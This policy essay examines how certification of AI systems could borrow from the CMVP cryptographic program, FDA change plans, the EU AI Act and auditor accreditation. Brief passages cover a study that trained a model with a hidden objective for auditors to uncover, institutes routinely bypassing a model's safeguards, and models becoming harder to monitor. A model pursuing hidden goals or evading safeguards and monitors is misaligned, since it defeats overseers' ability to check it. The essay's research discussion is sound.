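A plan for software that finds broken bones in X-rays might require the manufacturer to retrain the software every three months on images from new machines and test each new version on 2,000 X-rays that specialists have already examined. The manufacturer could release a new version only if it found at least 95% of the fractures, raised false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy bones, and did no worse for children than for adults. These numbers are invented, but a regulator could check rules like these in advance.

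The manufacturer does not need a list of affected assertions, because it tests the software on its entire job after every change. That is possible only because the job is narrow and specialists can agree on most of the right answers. The plan in this example would not cover a change that made the software find tumors as well. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart and examples to help manufacturers decide when they still have to make a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

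A developer could write a similar plan for an AI system that sorts job applications, or for the filter in the hospital example. A plan for a general-purpose assistant would have to be limited to particular changes and risks, since nobody can list all the assistant's uses, let alone agree on the right answers.

Change plans also rely on the company more than the CMVP does. Under an FDA plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again, while a CMVP laboratory has to handle even a correction to a vendor's contact details. An AI program could combine the two by having the authority approve the plan and an independent laboratory run the plan's tests.

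Even a good plan can overlook effects on other systems. In Schnurr's hospital, such a plan covers the update to the system that scores the risk of operations, and the update makes that system more accurate. But the harm appears in another vendor's product, which the plan was not meant to cover.

### What counts as a substantial modification in Europe

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems. A provider must carry out a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If another company makes the change, that company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider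 set them out in the first assessment and documented them.

The definition gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly at the start, because changes they have foreseen may not need a new assessment. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice. A narrow first assessment is easier to complete but leads to more reassessments. A very broad one could defeat the purpose of the rule, unless the assessor insists on evidence that the system stays safe across the whole range of changes described.

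Schnurr's example of a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants shows how hard the line is to draw. If the retailer starts using the system to judge promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyzes videos of candidates, it has probably made a substantial modification. The following changes are less clear:

- The retailer retrains the system on the last 12 months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
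- The retailer lowers the score that an applicant needs to reach the shortlist, using a setting that the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version, which significantly changes the accuracy of its predictions.

The second change could affect more applicants than either of the others, but a rule based on files would miss it because the change alters no code or weights.

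Schnurr wants EU regulators to publish criteria for recognizing substantial changes, a list of the layers at which changes occur (the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the people responsible), and examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial. Schnurr cites draft EU guidance on cybersecurity, in which the test is whether a software update creates new routes of attack or makes a known risk more likely or more serious. CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from predictable rules. But the proposals would also help regulators, and Schnurr accepts that someone would have to judge individual cases.

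These criteria are based on risk, which is better than counting changed parts, but they rely on the provider to foresee what a change will do. General EU guidance on product rules has the same weakness, because it allows a company to skip tests on aspects of a product that a modification did not affect. An engineer can identify those aspects after putting a new motor in a machine, but a developer often can't after retraining a language model.

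The approach also needs an original assessment for comparison, which general-purpose AI systems usually don't have. A company that turns a chatbot into a tool for filtering job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it doesn't change the chatbot itself. It is less clear what happens when personnel staff use the chatbot to summarize applications, or when an AI agent takes on such work without being told to. Companies can't look to past enforcement for guidance, because the high-risk rules were postponed and do not yet apply.

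### One-third of the computing power and 30% of the features

General-purpose models have a separate rule that resembles the CMVP's 30% limit. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model someone else has built becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", as quoted by PYMNTS. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than one-third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

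The two thresholds are close in size but measure different things.

| | CMVP's 30% rule | Commission's one-third rule |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Share of security features changed, in each of five categories | Computing power used for the modification, relative to the original training |
| Whom it covers | The module's vendor | Companies that modify another company's model |
| Below the threshold | A laboratory tests the changes and runs regression tests | The company does not become the model's provider |
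| Above the threshold | A laboratory tests the whole module | The company becomes the provider and documents the modification |

The CMVP uses its threshold to choose between two amounts of testing, while the Commission uses its own to decide who has legal duties. A company above the Commission's threshold has to document only its own changes to the model and the new training data, and no laboratory has to test the modified model.

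Computing power is also a poor guide to changes in behavior. The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If a model was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, the Commission's threshold would be 5 trillion tokens of further training. Training it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, about the number of examples that Betley and colleagues used, would involve 3 million tokens, one five-millionth of the original training. The CMVP's rule can also treat a trivial change and a dangerous one alike, but it counts features that matter to security, and a laboratory examines the change either way.

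The Commission set its threshold high so that most companies could adapt models without taking on the duties of a provider. That is reasonable for a rule about paperwork, but it would be a mistake to use the same number for an AI certificate, where the question is whether the old test results still apply. A company also may not know how much computing power the original developer used. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the guidelines provide substitute thresholds for that situation.

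The threshold does not apply to the original developer, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out. The guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reposted, treat everything the developer does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. By that reasoning, OpenAI's April 2025 update did not create a new model. Developers of the most capable models must instead assess and reduce systemic risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions. This is closer to auditing the developer than to certifying a version. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

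### Designing a certificate for a changing system

None of these programs could serve as the whole design for an AI certificate, but parts of them could be useful. The suggestions below are inferences from those programs and from the evidence on modified models.

The certificate could begin with an inventory of the system that records the hashes of the weights and each filter, the text of the instructions, the tools and permissions, and the rules for memory. The developer's servers could compare the running system with this inventory every day, and a laboratory could check the comparison without warning. This would prevent a developer from changing the system without anyone outside noticing, but it would not predict the effect of a change.

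After a change, the laboratory would run a fixed suite of regression tests. It should compare the new version with both the previous release and the originally certified version. If each update is allowed to score one percentage point below the last, five acceptable updates could leave the system five points below the originally certified version.

The suite would also need new tests. OpenAI's experience with flattery shows that a company can run an update through all its tests, pass them, and still release a bad update because none of the tests covered the problem. A laboratory could reserve part of its time for experts to explore the new version freely, and investigate if an expert senses that something is wrong.

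NIST generally makes vendors submit different kinds of change separately. Doing the same for AI systems would make it easier to find which change caused a problem. The laboratory would still have to test the final combination, since changes that look harmless separately may interact, as OpenAI suspected its own changes had.

Pre-approved ranges would suit changes that a developer can isolate and reverse. An authority might allow a developer to update its filter every week if the new filter blocked every attack on an agreed list without rejecting too many ordinary requests. It might allow mild compression of the model after the compressed version's answers were compared with the original's. Further training and powerful new tools are poor candidates because their effects are hard to confine to a range set beforehand.

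An inventory can reveal a new version as soon as the developer installs it, but not that attackers have found better methods or that another company's product has changed. A certificate that expired after six months would require a new review of the system even if every hash still matched. But OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so most versions of a product like that would be replaced before their certificates expired.

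Continuous monitoring can detect some changes that a laboratory would miss. If a service handles a million requests a day and one in 100,000 gets a harmful answer, it gives ten harmful answers a day. An update that doubles the rate would raise that to 20. A monitor that catches half of them would then flag about 70 a week instead of 35, a clear increase. A laboratory would need about 2.4 million trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the same change.

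However, monitoring finds a problem only after users have received the answers. That delay may be acceptable for flattery or minor errors but not for help with a biological weapon. An outsider would also need access to the developer's data. AISI has found that models are becoming harder to monitor. Monitoring can therefore reduce how long a bad update stays in use, but it can't replace testing for the most serious risks.

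An authority could use the monitor or the inventory to trigger automatic suspension of the certificate. A program should decide separately whether to switch off the service, because a hospital, for example, may need time to move to another system after the certificate is suspended. The trigger also needs a low false alarm rate. Even a 1% chance of a false alarm on an ordinary day would produce three or four a year on average.

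If any difference from the inventory suspended the certificate, a developer that urgently repaired its filter would lose certification even though the repair made the system safer. The CMVP has the same problem with urgent repairs to encryption modules. An AI program could give safeguard repairs provisional certification for two weeks while the laboratory tests them. For other changes, the developer could return to the last certified version, and the certificate would become valid again as soon as the system matched the inventory.

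That option exists only while the developer runs the model itself. Once the developer publishes the weights, the certificate would still apply to any copy whose hash matches the certified version, but nobody could make users of altered copies return to that version.

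## Who tests, who pays and who checks the testers

Retesting an AI system after every change would give a laboratory steady work, and the developer is the obvious party to pay for it. Under the CMVP, the vendor already chooses and pays the laboratory, so a strict laboratory risks losing customers to a more lenient one. The US and Canadian governments accept this conflict of interest and try to limit it by controlling which laboratories may test and reviewing their reports before issuing a certificate.

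### Becoming a laboratory

The National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), part of NIST, accredits the laboratories. Companies, universities, government bodies and even manufacturers from any country can apply under NIST's (2022) handbook for cryptographic testing, unless the validation authority's own rules exclude them. According to the handbook, accreditation does not guarantee a laboratory's performance.

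An applicant laboratory has a year to complete the process set out in NIST's management manual. Assessors first review how the laboratory manages its work. Someone from NVLAP leads the team, which includes at least one technical expert for the CMVP. The testers then take a written exam of about 100 questions on subjects such as physical security, algorithms and key handling. Everyone who tests modules, reviews the technical work or signs submissions must pass individually, and normally has to retake it every four years.

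Once at least two testers have passed, the assessors visit the laboratory for two or three days. The laboratory also does a trial run, testing an artifact the assessors supply and reporting on it as it would on a customer's module. CMVP officials judge the laboratory's competence from the report and make a recommendation to NVLAP, which decides whether to accredit the laboratory.

The laboratory must keep at least two certified testers and, after its first year, submit at least two test reports a year, so that officials can check whether its staff still have the necessary skills. NVLAP visits again after a year and then every two years, and can make unannounced visits. The laboratory must also send someone to the program's meetings for laboratory managers, which are usually annual and cover changes to the standards and guidance.

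### Independence from the vendor

A laboratory may not test a module if it helped build the module, has a stake in it or wrote its original design documents. The laboratory also may not own any part of the vendor, and the two must have completely separate management. These rules still allow a laboratory to depend on a single vendor for half its income.

NIST lets a laboratory write some of the documents that it checks. These include the security policy, the guidance for administrators, the report on the noise source, and a description of the module's possible states. The laboratory may only consolidate or reformat what the vendor has already recorded about an existing module. It must tell the authority which documents it wrote and keep a record that traces their contents to the vendor's originals.

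That record makes it hard for a laboratory to invent facts, but the arrangement still weakens its independence somewhat. A tester who wrote the security policy will probably find its instructions clear even if a buyer would not. The report on the noise source is a greater concern because it must contain an argument that the noise is unpredictable, and a laboratory that assembled that argument for the vendor is poorly placed to look for flaws in it. The government reviewers provide a second reading. An AI safety case consists almost entirely of argument, so a laboratory that reviews one should not write any of it.

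### Penalty points

NIST charges an extra fee when a report's complexity or poor quality takes up more of its reviewers' time, according to its list of cost recovery fees (NIST (2026)). Some of these cases also bring the laboratory penalty points:

| Points | Kind of problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unusual effort, but no error | The module uses a new technology |
| 1 | Basic process error | The laboratory leaves out a required document |
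| 2–3 | Significant quality error | The module changes during the review and the laboratory does not say so |
| 4 | Severe process error or misuse | The laboratory sends an unfinished report to hold a place in the queue |
| 5 | Security non-conformance or misrepresentation | Reviewers find a security flaw in the module |

A laboratory that reaches six points gets a chance to recheck its reports that are still waiting for review. If it accumulates 12 points within two years, the CMVP recommends that NVLAP suspend its accreditation. A suspended laboratory can't submit new work, and the CMVP may put its pending reports on hold, which delays its customers. The CMVP can also impose points after issuing a certificate if someone finds that the module does not conform.

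Because the limit is a fixed number of points, it is stricter for laboratories that submit more reports. A laboratory that submits only the minimum of two reports a year could have security failures in two of its four reports over two years and have only ten points. One that submits 100 reports in the same period would have 15 points after three such failures, an error rate of 3%. An AI certification program could limit the error rate instead, at least for laboratories with enough reports to calculate one.

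The points push against the commercial pressure to please the vendor, since a laboratory can get them for submitting a bad module but not for rejecting a good one. If a vendor thinks its laboratory is too strict and the two reach an impasse, the vendor can ask the authority for guidance, but it must copy in the laboratory, and the authority replies through the laboratory.

### Whether laboratories compete by being lenient

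The list of offenses shows that NIST thinks a laboratory might knowingly submit an incomplete report or misrepresent a module, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The apparent gap in the laboratory's data on Geomys's noise source is evidence of an oversight rather than leniency.

A lenient laboratory is also of limited use to a vendor, because reviewers return weak reports with comments and each round takes time. But the reviewers work from documents, so they might not catch a laboratory that skipped a test and described a plausible result.

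Environmental auditing provides better evidence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For some plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Those under the new system reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

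The experiment changed several rules at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. It also provides no direct evidence about CMVP laboratories, where officials question each report. But it is a strong reason not to let AI developers choose and pay their testers unless someone else repeats part of the work.

### Who could test AI systems

AI has far fewer qualified testers. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a letter from the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups opposing a California bill on AI auditors. The letter called the auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". These groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but Fathom, the advocacy group that backs the FRONTIER Act, supports outside testing and estimated in 2025 that only a handful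 of organizations, including itself, had the expertise to certify AI systems.

Nonprofits do much of the best-known work. METR and Transluce take no payment for their assessments inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so they have to fund their staff some other way. They can still depend on a developer for other things. METR's investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of access to an AI model, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reposted by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The model came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, $400,000 would pay for an entire limited audit. A nonprofit that had to buy such access might have to do a smaller investigation, so a developer can influence the work even if it doesn't pay the staff.

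The small number of testers creates another problem. METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a danger that its methods miss could go unnoticed at both companies.

Commercial firms could expand faster because clients' fees would pay for new staff. Anthropic has already brought in the consulting firm Accenture. BABL AI, which audits AI systems and so has a commercial interest in the rules for auditors, sent its chief executive, Shea Brown, to testify for the California bill that the trade groups opposed. A large consulting firm may also hope to sell a developer other services, which gives it a reason to avoid a harsh report even if the audit fee is fixed.

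Government institutes such as AISI do not need clients, but they have mostly relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily. A government may also be reluctant to fail its own companies' products if it wants those companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals.

Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of AI still use only public information and products. When developers give more access, they usually negotiate a separate contract each time and can influence what the assessor examines, when it does so, and what it publishes. They propose standard terms, compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

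### The first rules for AI testers

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, the bill BABL AI had supported. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state AI law. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the registry.

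The legislature softened the independence rules before passing the law. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to the official summary of the final law, auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit, and a general rule against conflicts of interest covers past employment and other ties.

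Registration is also a much weaker check than NVLAP accreditation. Auditors must pay a fee and supply information about themselves, but the summary mentions no exam, site visit or trial audit. Even so, the state agency that would have run an earlier version of the program estimated its cost at $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

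In May 2026, the Illinois legislature passed a bill that would make frontier developers with revenue above $500 million hire an outside auditor every year. By July, the governor had signaled that he would sign it. The auditors would have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no detailed ones exist yet for frontier AI, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both claim to have complied.

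Nobody has yet built an accreditation system like NVLAP's, which covers cryptography testers, for those who test frontier AI systems. The UK's plans concern bodies that certify how companies manage AI, and the American bills that would license verifiers have not passed. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation program with several tiers and specialties, overseen by an "auditor of auditors". Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies.

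Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that governments explore licensing evaluators and pay them directly or through a pooled fund, so that no evaluator would depend on a single developer. The draft bill it circulated later that year only required evaluators to register.

### A market in private regulators

Licensing could also give private firms a role in designing regulation. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, proposed that governments license private regulators and make AI companies buy their services. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate. Each private regulator would develop its own way of achieving those outcomes and compete for clients, and would lose its license if it didn't achieve them.

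Letting private verifiers set their own tests is attractive in a field without an agreed test. A verifier could replace an outdated AI test within a week, far faster than governments have replaced the CMVP's standards. Verifiers would also have a reason to find cheaper and less intrusive methods, because developers would prefer them. They could pay AI experts market salaries, which a government agency often can't. If five verifiers used five different tests, the industry could not train all its models to pass a single one.

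California's SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, began as an attempt to create such a market. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the original bill, under which the attorney general would designate private organizations to certify AI products. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, its developer would have a defense against a lawsuit, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Certification would be voluntary, but this protection would give developers a strong reason to seek it.

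The bill had few safeguards against weak certifiers. Applicants would write their own plans for certifying AI, and the attorney general could reject those plans but not modify them. Applicants would also audit their own independence from the industry. Fathom sponsored the bill and hoped to become a certifier. According to the committee's analysis, immunity discourages care and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. The Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which often disagree about liability, both opposed the bill.

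The legislature then removed most of the market. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces the changes. Lawmakers first replaced the defense with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. They later dropped the presumption and proposed a state commission to set standards. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to judge AI in every industry. The final version includes neither the presumption nor the commission.

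Newsom signed SB 813 on the same day as AB 1405. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By January 2028, the state must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and develop procedures for suspending them. Applicants for designation propose their own benchmarks and methods. The organizations may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the companies they assess, but the payment may not depend on the result.

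McNerney's law, which Newsom signed (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*), sets up a way to vet testers but creates little of the demand that a regulatory market needs. Developers do not have to hire a verifier, and hiring one does not protect them from lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit that followed one of the state's standards, but the audit does not settle the case.

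### Shopping for an easy verifier

If developers had to hire a verifier, many would look for a lenient one. Suppose one verifier approves nine systems out of ten and another approves six. Unless customers trust the second one's approval much more, developers will prefer the first, and the second will have to relax its tests or go out of business.

Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to watch the results and discipline private regulators that fall short. This could work for common harms. For example, if medical chatbots approved by one regulator gave patients 1,000 wrong doses a year, and similar chatbots approved by another gave 100, officials could see the difference.

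Catastrophes are too rare for officials to judge verifiers by whether their clients cause one. Suppose a strict verifier's clients together have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient verifier's clients have a 3% chance. After five years, the strict verifier has a 95% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has an 86% chance, so officials would probably learn which was which only after a disaster.

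The CMVP can detect lenient testing before it leads to harm because its laboratories all test against the same standard. A vendor that changes laboratories faces the same assertions, and government reviewers can see whether the new laboratory has dealt with each one. SB 813 lets every verifier propose its own methods, which is the main advantage of a regulatory market. But it also makes leniency harder to recognize, because an easy test can be mistaken for an innovative one.

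An authority could reduce shopping for lenient verifiers by assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a fund that all developers pay into. That would also remove much of the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. A milder measure would let developers choose their verifier but send some approved systems to a second one. If one in five of a verifier's approvals were wrong, rechecking ten of them would have an 89% chance of finding at least one mistake, as long as the second verifier was reliable. Developers should also have to disclose every verifier they approach. Otherwise, a company could try three and publish only the most favorable report.

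### Which checks an AI program could borrow

The judgments in this table are inferences from the CMVP's rules and the present state of AI testing.

| CMVP check | Usable for AI now? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on testing what the laboratory designed or owns | Yes | Nothing, though the rule should also cover free computing and other business with the developer |
| Site visits | Yes, for security and record-keeping | A way to judge the quality of the tests themselves |
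| Points for incomplete or misleading reports | Yes | Nothing |
| Points for approving a faulty system | No | An agreed definition of a fault |
| Government review of reports | Partly | A list of tests that every report must cover |
| Proficiency exam | Partly | Agreed answers on how to test AI |
| Trial artifact | Partly | A supply of AI models with known faults |

An AI program could adopt the independence rules immediately, because a tester's financial interest is a problem whatever the product. Officials also do not need to agree on how many failures are acceptable before they can penalize a laboratory for hiding a failed test.

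An exam for testers could already cover statistics, computer security and the handling of confidential data. For example, examiners could ask how many trials without a failure are needed to support a claimed failure rate, because that question has a right answer. They could not fairly ask which scaffold accurately measures a model's abilities, since researchers have not settled this.

A trial with planted faults is more promising because the examiners would know what the laboratory ought to find. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a similar exercise. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without being told the objective. Three teams found it. The fourth did not, and it could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data. A trial would therefore have to give every laboratory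 the same access, or the results would partly reflect differences in access.

An accreditor could test each applicant laboratory on ten models, some with planted faults and some without, so that a laboratory could not pass by reporting a fault in every model. A laboratory that guessed at random would have a one in 1,024 chance of sorting all ten correctly. The accreditor would need new models for each round, because laboratories would soon learn what kinds of fault to expect. A laboratory that did well might still miss faults that arise naturally in training, which may be harder to find than planted ones.

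This kind of trial requires much less agreement than certification, because examiners have to agree that the planted behavior is a fault, but not on how safe a real system must be before release. An accreditor could therefore start to test laboratories before anyone has written a standard for AI systems. Examiners would be hard to find, since the few organizations able to build the models are also likely to apply for accreditation. A government institute such as AISI would be a better choice because it does not compete for clients.

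## What joint ownership by two governments adds

The officials who check CMVP laboratories come from two governments, and neither government can normally validate a module alone. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security have signed agreements on running the program, and under NIST's 2025 manual they make decisions jointly. A laboratory that wants a ruling on how to apply the standard must send its question to both agencies, so it can't try the more lenient one first. Under the manual, both governments normally review each report, but the two program managers decide how to handle it, so the amount of double-checking may vary.

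The *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2026) for March 2026 covers 17 modules. NIST acts as the American authority and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security as the Canadian one, so a single document records each module's validation in both countries. It states that neither agency has tested the products' reliability or offers a warranty. Two officials signed it on 16 April, six weeks after the earliest of the modules was validated. The signatures therefore record decisions the governments had already made, rather than serving as a final check before buyers can rely on a certificate.

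The partnership is unequal. In 2026 NIST charges $16,000 to $19,000 to review a new module, depending on its security level, while Canada charges nothing. NIST also accredits the laboratories, runs the public database and writes the documents that adapt the international standard. NIST could probably continue the program alone, but Canada would have to rebuild most of it if NIST left.

### When only one government signs

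Sometimes a country's laws prevent information about a product from crossing the border. That country's authority then validates the product alone and, where it can, presents the certificate to the other authority to sign. The manual gives detailed rules for modules covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on exporting military technology.

| | Ordinary module | Module under ITAR |
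|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the report | Normally both governments | NIST only |
| Who signs | Both governments | NIST; the Canadian field reads "Not Applicable – ITAR" |
| Security policy | Public | Confidential |
| Public entry | Names the vendor, module and version | Gives the certificate number, dates, level, laboratory and a few general details, but no names |
| After a change | Often keeps its certificate number | Always gets a new certificate |

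The vendor must state in a signed letter that the rules apply. The public list then shows that NIST validated a module, but not what it was or who made it. The exception removes this public information as well as the second government's review. The manual describes such cases as rare, which limits how much is lost. If an AI program had to treat most frontier models this way, the second government would not review most of them.

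### What the second government contributes

A second government can supply more reviewers, though the Intel module's 250-day wait shows that two governments still don't have enough. Joint ownership also widens the market, since a vendor can sell to Canadian departments without paying for a separate evaluation.

A second government's review is a more useful check when its mistakes differ from the first's. Suppose each government's reviewers miss 20% of flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 4%. But they read the same laboratory report. If that report omits the evidence for 10% of flaws, neither government can find those. The share that both miss then rises to about 11%, even though each still misses 20%. A second government would be a better check if it repeated some of the tests instead of only rereading the paperwork.

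Joint decisions also protect against improper approvals better than against improper refusals. If American officials wanted to approve a favored company's faulty module, they would need Canada to agree. If they wanted to punish a company by withholding its certificate, they could refuse on their own. Canada would know what had happened, which might embarrass the American officials, but it couldn't issue the joint certificate alone. Requiring two signatures would therefore not resolve Londoño's fear that officials will use AI approvals against companies they dislike.

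The two governments are also unlikely to expose a weakness that both want to keep. NIST's archived web page *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* describes the Canadian centre as a branch of the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), the signals intelligence agency. CSE works closely with its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA). In 2013 The New York Times reported on leaked NSA memos about Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers that appeared to contain a secret way for the NSA to predict them. CSE had been running the process for an international standard that was to include Dual EC. According to the memos, the NSA privately won CSE over and eventually became the standard's sole editor. This episode concerned a standard, not a CMVP certificate, but Canada's signature on a certificate should give little extra reassurance to a buyer who distrusts the NSA.

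### Certifying separately and recognizing the result

Under Common Criteria, the international scheme for security products such as firewalls and smart cards, some countries issue their own certificates and the other members agree to recognize them. There is no shared authority. The arrangement aims to let people buy or use a certified product "without the need for further evaluation". The Canadian centre takes part in this scheme too, and Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists it as an "authorizing" member, one that issues certificates for others to accept. Some members, such as the United Kingdom, which stopped issuing certificates in 2019, only accept those from abroad.

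Under the CMVP, NIST and the Canadian centre can both read a laboratory's report before they validate a module, but under recognition, a German buyer of a product certified in Canada must trust a review that no German official took part in. A lenient certifier could also attract vendors from any country, because its certificates would be accepted in the same markets as a strict one's. Experts from other member countries therefore examine each certifier periodically, and they watch a new one carry out a real certification before they accept its work.

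Even with peer review, the members have narrowed what they recognize. Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), which measure how deeply evaluators examined a product. The arrangement of May 2000 covered certificates up to EAL4, at which evaluators look at some of the source code, but a new arrangement replaced it in September 2014. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a summary by Germany's cybersecurity agency (BSI), members now recognize ordinary product certificates only up to EAL2, which does not require evaluators to read source code. They also recognize certificates that strictly follow a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements that experts from several countries write for one type of product.

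The change was meant to make results easier to compare and reproduce across countries. It suggests governments will accept each other's verdicts more readily when the requirements are specific than when certifiers use their own judgment. Most AI evaluations still require much judgment, so an AI recognition agreement signed now would probably cover only simple claims, such as which version of a model a laboratory tested.

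The European Union has moved from national schemes toward a common one, EUCC. According to atsec, which runs testing laboratories, national schemes in the EU have been unable to issue new Common Criteria certificates since the start of March 2026, and EUCC is the only scheme with mutual recognition there. atsec now also runs a certification body that can issue certificates at the EU's "high" level. That body has approved two of atsec's own laboratories, in Sweden and Germany, and plans to work with both. In the CMVP, by contrast, only government officials can issue a certificate.

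### Joint testing of AI

No two governments jointly certify AI systems. The American and British institutes came closest to a joint review in late 2024, when they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published the results together. Both found that they could routinely get past the safeguards built into the version of Claude they tested. Their agreement is useful evidence because they used different sets of attacks.

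The two institutes got different results when they compared o1's hacking ability with that of other models. On the American institute's 40 public challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best other model solved 35%. On the British institute's apprentice-level challenges, many of which were private, o1 solved 36% and the best other model solved 46%. Because the institutes set different challenges, both results could be correct. But a certificate that required o1 to be no better at hacking than earlier models would have depended on which institute did the testing. The institutes presented their results as preliminary and did not rule on whether either model was safe to release.

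A larger group, the network that wrote the guide to automated evaluation, began joint exercises at about the same time. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, answering from a supplied text without inventing facts, and performance in several languages. They found that minor differences in method could change the results, as could the techniques hosting companies use to run a model more cheaply. Two institutes could therefore get different scores for what they thought was the same model.

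The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Participants tested two models with public weights, using more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. Safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. The reliability of the grading also varied, because an AI model that judged the answers did not always agree with human reviewers. A laboratory could pass a model that was less safe in Telugu if it tested only in English, and it might miss the problem if it relied on an AI grader. An international program could assign each language to a country whose testers speak it, which is a stronger reason to involve several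 governments than any the CMVP provides.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, concerned AI agents. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the exercise's subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) says the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The participants focused more on how to test agents than on the models' scores, and AISI gives the aim as building "common best practices for testing AI agents". The published lists of participants for the second and third exercises do not include the United States.

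### What the institutes can do in 2026

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom took over as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says the network has refocused on the science behind evaluation. The network publishes guidance but does not issue certificates, and it cannot make a developer hand over a model.

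Its members have very different powers. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still depend mainly on developers' cooperation. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and restrict their sale in Europe. A joint decision would be hard to enforce evenly if only some signatories could compel developers to cooperate.

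The United States took part in the network's December 2025 meeting in San Diego, which the center hosted. But in February 2026 NIST wrote that the center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Taking part on those terms is normal in international standards work, but it is a much looser commitment than the signed agreements behind the CMVP. Other members would have reason to hesitate before accepting the center's verdict in place of their own.

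### Obstacles to a shared AI certificate

Secret tests would be difficult to share among ten members. The American government might show its classified benchmark of hacking abilities to Britain, Canada and Australia, because they already exchange intelligence. Kenya or France would probably have to accept the result on trust. Canada's close ties to the United States make it a weaker check, but they would also make it one of the few countries able to review the evidence. A certificate could separate public results, signed by every member, from classified results, signed only by the countries that have seen them. The ITAR exception already works this way, except that the whole certificate is secret.

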